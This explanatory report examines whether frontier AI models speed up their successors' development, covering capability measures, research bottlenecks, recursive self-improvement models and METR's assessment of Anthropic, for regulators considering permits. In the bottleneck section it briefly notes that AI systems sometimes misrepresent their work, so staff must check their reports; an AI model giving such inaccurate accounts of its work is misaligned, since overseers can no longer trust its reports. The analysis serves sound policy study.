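# Does frontier AI development speed up further AI progress, and how should regulators weigh it?

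## What does it mean to say that one AI system speeds up the next?

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, can make later models arrive sooner in three ways. A developer can use one model to help build the next. If the developer also sells access to the model, rivals can study it, and the income can pay for more chips. A government that requires permission to build or release frontier models has to understand this effect before it can decide whether to count it for or against an applicant.

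### How developers make frontier models

A frontier model has three technical inputs. Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips, often thousands in one data centre, and developers measure it in FLOP, a count of individual arithmetic operations. Data is the text, images and other material the model learns from. Algorithms determine what the chips do with the data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds the people who produce all three and run the training.

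Development starts with design, when researchers choose the model's structure, dataset and training method. Training comes next and uses more compute than any other step. Developers then enhance the model, for example by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Finally, they deploy the model, and many copies can run at the same time.

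A later model can be better because more chips went into it or because somebody found a better way to use the same chips. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is an example of the second. Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors had about as much data and compute as others had before them. In *Takeoff Forecast*, an attempt to predict how fast AI could automate its own development, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) group algorithms and data together as software. They expect the strongest feedback in software, since a developer can apply a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale.

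### How evaluators track capability

A single benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) cannot track progress for long, because models eventually reach the top score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, therefore combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale. A model rates highly if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. The index can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. On this scale, which has no natural unit, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at about 162.

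The other common measure is the length of task a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

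Both measures are weighted towards work that a computer can mark. METR tried to correct for this in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, even as other abilities kept growing exponentially. This makes it harder to infer research ability from a coding score, since choosing what to investigate is a large part of research.

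### Three claims about speed

People who discuss the pace of AI make three different claims, and often slide from one to another:

- Capabilities are rising fast.
- The rate of rise is itself increasing.
- A particular AI system caused part of the increase.

There is plenty of evidence for a fast rise. Newsroom America reports that task length in METR's original plot doubles every four months. But a steady doubling, however quick, does not mean that the rate of doubling is increasing. It makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same distance.

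Whether the rate of progress has gone up depends partly on the scale used to measure it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models without giving the distance between them, which a claim of acceleration requires. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives an example. He re-estimated METR's time horizons on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A series of models improving at a steady pace would appear to speed up as its horizon passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

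There is fairly good evidence that AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines described those three best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning puzzles that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three draw mainly on programming and mathematics, so the finding may not extend to work that is harder to check.

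A single jump in capabilities can also be mistaken for a lasting increase in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at its Mythos model, with the pace otherwise unchanged, but he thinks the scores of its unreleased models rule this out. The difference matters to regulators because a single jump brings later capabilities forward once, by a fixed amount, while a faster pace brings them forward by more each month it lasts.

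None of this identifies a cause. The break that Epoch AI found coincides with reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning, and people can invent a training method without help from an AI system. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says some of the more recent speed-up came from AI becoming easier to improve, not from more research effort. Anthropic's own safety policy considers both rate and cause. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires both that progress reach twice the fastest sustained earlier rate and that AI automation plausibly explain it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, with about 80% of the current acceleration tentatively attributed to AI help. That estimate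 also addresses cause, but for all the company's AI tools together.

A permit covers one system. If an agency refuses it, the world loses whatever that system would have contributed but keeps everything else, including the chips, the researchers and the help they already get from older models. So the fact that AI capabilities are improving quickly, even at an increasing rate, is no evidence against a particular permit application unless someone shows that the system would contribute to that improvement.

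### Uplift, progress multiplier and time pulled forward

Three quantities help to make that connection, and they can differ a great deal in size.

*Uplift* is how much faster a person or team completes given work with AI than without it. In a survey of people who use AI tools, METR (2026) distinguished uplift in speed (how much less time tasks take) from uplift in value (how much more the work is worth to the person, the team or its leadership). Uplift in speed can overstate the benefit of AI, because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that they would not have bothered with before. Saving a lot of time on a task of little value does little to advance research.

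The *progress multiplier* is the rate at which AI capabilities improve divided by what that rate would be without AI help. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a narrower version that covers only software and assumes no major growth in compute. With a multiplier of 5, one week of work with AI achieves what would take five weeks without it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) illustrates a threefold rate of progress with a scenario in which every year brings gains as large as those from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, which took about three years.

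Uplift normally exceeds the multiplier, often by a lot. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI system that makes the coding in AI research about 100 times faster. They guess that overall software progress would be only 5 times faster, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to discuss the results. Cotra works in the opposite direction, from progress back to labour. In her simple model, capability is the product of training compute and software efficiency, so their growth rates add. Suppose each supplies half of the growth. If compute keeps growing as before, software progress has to triple for the total to double (1 + 1 = 2, and 1 + 3 = 4). Cotra herself estimates that software progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times faster, and she widens that range to 2 to 3.

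Software progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then become 4 to 9 times as productive to make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, since good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The equal weights are an assumption, and other weights would give different numbers, but progress would very likely still speed up by less than labour productivity, so a developer whose staff work ten times faster may be improving its models only twice as fast.

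*Time pulled forward* is how much sooner a given capability arrives because a particular system was built or released. Take a developer whose next model needs nine months of work at the normal rate. With the help of its current model it works at 1.5 times that rate. In six months it does nine months' work, so the next model arrives three months early. In general,

time pulled forward = (multiplier − 1) × time spent at the faster rate,

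which here is 0.5 × 6 = 3 months. (The 1.5 applies to the whole process of making the next model. Coding that went 1.5 times faster would save less.) Duration matters as much as the multiplier does: a threefold rate that lasts one month pulls things forward by only two months.

The baseline also matters. A progress multiplier compares work with AI to work without any AI, but a permit covers one model, and a developer without that model would rarely have no AI at all. Suppose a new model gives a multiplier of 1.5, so work that would take nine months without AI takes six. If the developer's previous model already gave a multiplier of 1.3, the same work would have taken a little under seven months without the new model. The new model has therefore brought its successor forward by about four weeks, rather than the three months suggested by the multiplier alone.

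### The routes from one model to the next

An AI system speeds up the next one most directly when its developer uses it in research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, counts any use of AI that accelerates work on improving AI systems as automation, which includes much ordinary assistance. Models can write the software that trains other models, help to design chips, and generate or sort training data, so they can affect every technical input at once. Davidson describes a loop in which a more capable model supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces a more capable model. Each stage can be weak or strong. If the loop continues through successive generations with less and less human work, it is usually called recursive self-improvement.

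Releasing a model can also help other people speed up AI development. Rivals can use the model in their own research, or train on its outputs to copy part of its ability (distillation). If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and build on them. A rival may also benefit from learning that an approach works. Algorithms, data and trained models are easy to share, as Sastry and colleagues stress, whereas a chip can only be in one place. Developers evidently take the leakage of know-how seriously. Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the cuts were directed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that the company believes the information would help rivals, but it doesn't show how much they would gain.

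An AI system can also speed up the next one by bringing in money from customers and investors, but this takes longer. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. Companies can spend this revenue on compute. Investors can provide money earlier if a successful release persuades them that revenue will follow. Either way, companies have to turn the money into chips and data centres before it speeds up development.

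### Where a permit can apply

A permit is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. The applicant submits evidence, and the agency grants the permit, refuses it or attaches conditions. The law could require a permit before a frontier model is trained, used internally or released to the public, or at all three stages. At any stage, the agency could set a condition on acceleration that the applicant must satisfy, or weigh acceleration as one factor among several.

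Internal use is easy to overlook. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. In most of the more than 20 enacted and proposed US and EU legal texts the paper examines, the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and some definitions expressly include internal use. Whether a law that requires a permit to "deploy" a model covers use inside the developer's own laboratory might therefore depend on how the law defines the word.

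That choice determines which routes the agency can affect. A release permit governs what rivals, customers and investors get from the model, but the developer can still use the model in research for as long as it likes. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep a growing number of their best systems in-house, possibly for their whole working lives, because automating the scarce labour of AI researchers helps whoever is ahead to get further ahead. A model that stays in-house would never need a release permit. A permit for internal use would cover it, and would let the agency test the finished model before research staff rely on it. A training permit comes earliest and can hold back every route, but there is no model to test yet, so the agency has to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

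## How can AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors?

How much a new model helps its developer's research depends on which parts of the work it can do and how long the other parts take. Researchers first think of a possible improvement, write code to try it, run experiments and look at the results. The best ideas go into a large training run. Staff then test the finished model, and the cycle starts again.

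### Where AI enters the research cycle

Automation has gone furthest in coding. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Staff still have to explain what they want, wait for the result and check it. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. METR (2026) warns that doubling the length of task a model can handle does not double the degree of automation. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take more human work to fix.

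AI's skill at choosing what to try, which researchers call "taste", is harder to judge. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, see signs that it is improving fast, though the evidence is less clear than for software engineering. In one project, Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. They scored 97% on the project's measure of improvement, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time scored 23%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report another Anthropic comparison, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at making research decisions 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Both results come from one company on problems it picked, but they suggest that AI can do more than carry out other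 people's ideas.

An AI system can write, launch and monitor an experiment, but the experiment still needs chips to run on. This computation is a large part of what developers spend. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of its models. AI can save some of the compute used for experiments by making the code more efficient or choosing experiments better.

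Extra researchers can do little to speed up final training runs, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can partly get around this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach a given level of capability with less training. Nobody knows how far either approach can go.

Some results take much longer to evaluate than others. A researcher can find out in minutes whether a program runs faster, but may need a very large run to find out whether a new model design works at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little time and computing power. AI systems also sometimes misrepresent their work, so staff have to spend time checking the systems' reports.

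### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project takes one month without AI, and AI makes a share *p* of the work go *s* times faster. The rest of the work still takes 1 − *p* of a month and the faster part takes *p*/*s*, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If coding takes up half of a one-month project and becomes ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 months, which is about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding were instant, the other half-month of work would remain, so faster coding alone can at most double the project's speed. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program.

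Once coding is fast, making it even faster does little to speed up research overall. If half the work is done 10 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1.82. Doing that half 100 times faster raises the speed-up only to 1.98, while extending the tenfold gain to 60% of the work raises it to 2.17. An agency reviewing a new AI model would therefore want to know which tasks it takes over from people, more than how quickly it does tasks that older models could already do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats these as separate effects. In its 2026 model of AI research, better technology gets more research out of each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

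The work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research, so the last few tasks matter a great deal. If AI does its part almost instantly, automating 90% of the work allows a tenfold speed-up, and automating 99% allows a hundredfold one. Research could therefore speed up only modestly for years, while people still do a good part of it, and then sharply as they hand over the rest.

The formula assumes that the steps happen in sequence and that each project needs the same mix of work as before. But researchers can start a second project while the first one is training. They can also do more of the work that has become faster, and there is good evidence that they do.

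### Why code has grown faster than research

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day (that is, added it to the company's shared collection) in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This is a larger rise than the strictest reading of the bottleneck formula allows. If every project needed fixed amounts of code and other work, and the other work took half the time and got no faster, staff could at most double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. The eightfold rise means that they are writing much more code for each unit of other work, but how useful the extra code is remains unclear.

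Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research people get done when they produce eight times as much code. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI has not sped up their other work, that a line of code is as good as it used to be, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. In the simplest version, a Cobb-Douglas function, research output is proportional to the square root of code output, so eight times the code gives √8 ≈ 2.83 times the research per person.

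This result might seem to depend on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. At σ = 0 the two are useless without each other, like left and right shoes. At σ = 1 the function is Cobb-Douglas, and above 1 each can increasingly stand in for the other. If *g* is how much faster coding has become per hour, *M* the rise in code output and *U* the rise in research output per person, then with half the time originally spent on coding

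U = [0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

Setting σ = 0 in the first equation gives back the bottleneck formula. Kwa set *M* to 8 and solved for the other quantities:

| σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
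| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have shifted their time away from coding, so the extra code must come from a huge gain in coding speed, which frees many hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will have spent more time coding, and a much smaller gain in speed explains the same output. The two effects nearly cancel, partly by luck, because they cancel best when code output has risen about 7.4 times, which is close to the 8 used here.

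The answer depends much more on the quality of the code. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and when Kwa allows for this, his estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 times. AI systems may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. At the middle figure of 1.83, Anthropic's real increase in code would be about 4.4 times, which lowers the estimate for research output per person to roughly 2 times. Researchers may also write code of little value, such as a web page for viewing one set of results, or write too much because they enjoy it. Having considered all this, Kwa still thinks coding agents have probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with a central estimate of 2.5 times.

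Some of his colleagues disagree. Nate Rush finds a doubling plausible, but objects to changing one's mind so much because of a single metric. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy, and that about half of what remains after adjusting for this might have very low value, which would leave perhaps 2.5 times as much real code. By the square-root rule, that is only 1.6 times as much research per person. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar point about AI's share of code. Its guess is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. A reader replied that developers are still responsible for what they merge, so this would require a large fall in the quality of merged code. Anthropic could settle much of this by having people grade samples of its old and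 new code.

Kwa converts research output per person into the pace of progress using a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, 2.83 times the research per person gives 1.77 times the pace, and doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the research per person. Eight times the code therefore yields less than twice the pace of progress, and only about 1.3 times on Rush's guesses. Either figure fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that its speed-up was "well short of" a doubling.

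### When better software speeds up its own improvement

So far we have treated the AI system as a fixed tool, but the research it speeds up also produces better AI systems. The simplest model of this feedback assumes that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays the same. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a developer gets from each chip. When it doubles, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers.

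Against this, good ideas get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research anyone has done so far. To double efficiency once, cumulative research then has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). It grows by that factor every time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now working on it. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives

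time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each doubling takes less time than the last, and slows if *r* is below 1, because each doubling takes longer.

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Fifth doubling, if the first takes 6 months | Doublings until the pace is 10 times the original |
|---|---|---|---|
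| 0.7 | 1.35 | 20 months | never |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.8 months | about 20 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.6 months | about 7 |

Small differences in *r* greatly change how much efficiency must improve before progress becomes ten times faster. If *r* is 1.2, efficiency must double 20 times, a millionfold gain, and developers could well run out of possible improvements before then. If *r* is 1.9, the gain needed is only about 130-fold.

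Estimates of *r* are spread across this range. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill used historical data on three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. The timing also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If it took six months, the formula would give just over a year and a half at *r* = 1.9, but about four years at 1.2.

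Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* at about 1. If progress is steady, one can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. They take efficiency and input to each triple every year, which gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. But they also list other published estimates of efficiency growth, from 2.5 times a year for the first and largest stage of training at frontier scale to 10 times a year for the whole process. If research input still triples, these estimates would put *r* between 0.8 and 2.1. Because that range includes values below and above 1, the data cannot yet show whether progress would accelerate or fade.

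Even with *r* below 1, the switch to full automation could cause a burst of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI systems cost about as much to run as today's models. Frontier developers now employ thousands. Such a large increase in the workforce would speed up progress at first, and *r* would determine whether the speed-up then grew or died away. The model includes only the number of AI researchers, but each generation should be more capable as well as cheaper to run, which would strengthen the feedback.

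AI research is not yet fully automated, so the current question is whether the loop can sustain itself while people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the return to research (their *r* of about 1), how much more research a more capable model makes possible, and how much capability a gain in efficiency adds. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where, on past trends, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must make 1% more research possible, or about 15% more per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

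The actual gain has probably been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point if spread evenly. The fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and it describes people's work, which is only one of the inputs to research. But the average would not show a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been growing. If they are right that the loop is below its threshold, AI help still makes the next model arrive sooner, though the speed-up would fade without more chips or staff.

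An acceleration could also stop partway. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of model training until another part limits further progress. Some parts have a hard limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can only become twice as efficient. Progress may also be fast only in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. This would both help and complicate a permit system, since an agency would get warning from the first areas to speed up, but those areas include much of AI research itself.

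### Does a shortage of compute stop the feedback?

The main objection to the feedback model is that it leaves out experiments. Better software lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, but testing their ideas also takes chips. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

How much extra researchers help when compute is scarce depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by thinking harder and running fewer, better-designed experiments. If it is below 1, extra researchers add less and less unless compute grows too. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out when the feedback loop would lead to explosive growth with fixed compute. If the elasticity is above 1, an *r* above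 1 is enough. If it is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight in research. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, that threshold is about 1.8, which is higher than most of Ho and Whitfill's range. If the elasticity is below 1, growth can explode only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that a fixed team of humans would have set off the explosion alone, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

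They then tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 by looking at how much more compute per employee the companies bought as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the companies bought a lot more, compute and employees are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

A second version gave the opposite result. Frontier models have been getting larger, so experiments may need more compute each year to be informative about the frontier. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. The price of a FLOP has fallen steeply, but the price of one of these experiments has risen faster than wages, and the companies still spent a growing share of their money on them. That suggests staff could not replace experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10,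 which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers are no use without more experiments.

Neither estimate can support a strong conclusion. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was constant, an error in its value would cancel out, but if it changed over time, it could badly distort the second estimate, which in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The later estimate for OpenAI is that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, which is very far from a third, though the two ratios may not count the same things. Cunningham and colleagues,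 who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson argues that experiments often do have to grow with the models, because the improvements that help large models most take the most compute to find and confirm. Cunningham and colleagues cite related work that found algorithms improving by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Some better algorithms may therefore do little until a developer has the compute to train a larger model with them. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and could get better at it. A one-off improvement would not change the conclusion, however. If researchers learned to rely on experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many, but the number would then stop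 growing again. To change the conclusion, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

If the objection is right and the elasticity is below 1, there is a ceiling on how fast research can go with today's chips, but it may be very high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson finds that, at an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. With equal weights on labour and compute, the ceiling would fall to 4 times at an elasticity of 0.67 and 2 times at 0.5. At 30 times, a year of progress would take 12 days, which would hardly reassure a regulator even though compute would be the bottleneck in the long run.

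Compute also grows, with the world's stock of AI chips increasing about 3.3-fold a year. Under Greenblatt's rule, tripling a developer's compute multiplies its research input by 1.6 without help from AI. Developers also choose how to divide their chips between experiments and AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share may have been tiny, but the company evidently thought more AI labour was worth giving up some experiments.

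Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate needs experiments more than further modelling. In the most direct test, a developer would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare what they achieve. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

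## Has AI already made AI development faster?

The best evidence comes from the internal records of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic let outsiders examine its records, while the other two published their own figures. All three use AI for far more of their research than they did a year or two ago, but they give different answers on whether their models are improving faster as a result.

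### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic had some reason to welcome a high figure, since it was about to sell shares to the public and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the industry to slow down, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

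Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous. The team would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old pace. The claim covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result.

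The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR plotted each model's score against time, using the date most employees gained access for models that Anthropic never released. In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz points out that an earlier estimate, made without the newest of the unreleased models, was about 1.7.

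The figure of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, which determines how far apart two scores really are. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, or almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR also based its conclusion on other evidence, most of which is secret.

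METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is harder to check. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. For both to be true, AI help must have grown as the other factors faded, but there is little public evidence of this. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. They reported "signs of life" of AI working more independently, but METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

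Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether a finding depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Even the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

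METR disclosed two other possible sources of bias. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. However, its staff do not seem to have set out to find a large effect. Mowshowitz writes that they had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

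### What Anthropic had told the public in August

Brinsa reports that Anthropic, in the public version of its August 2026 risk report, acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

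METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, but it mattered because 2 is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic still said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In the amended filing of 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

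An outside evaluator would have had trouble answering this question by testing models. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development. METR had ten business days of access for testing and used five tasks, including a low-budget version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Such tasks show what a model can do for a researcher, but not how fast the company is moving, which depends on how its staff use the model and what else slows them down. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's published summary, though METR approved the final text.

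### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

In October, Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. They voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra takes it a little more seriously because it is close to the roughly tenfold gain in labour productivity that would be needed in her model to explain a doubling of overall progress.

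METR has good reason to be wary of such polls. In early 2025 it ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and it decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had cut their time by about 20%. They thought they were working about 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, when they were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

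That result describes the models of early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, says newer data suggest that more recent models materially speed developers up. By then, however, the trial had stopped working well. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to risk doing the work without it. This left the tasks where AI helped least, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data implied. Many developers had also begun running several AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) at the same time. Someone working on four tasks at once may take longer over each one and still finish more in a day, so the time spent on a single task no longer measures productivity.

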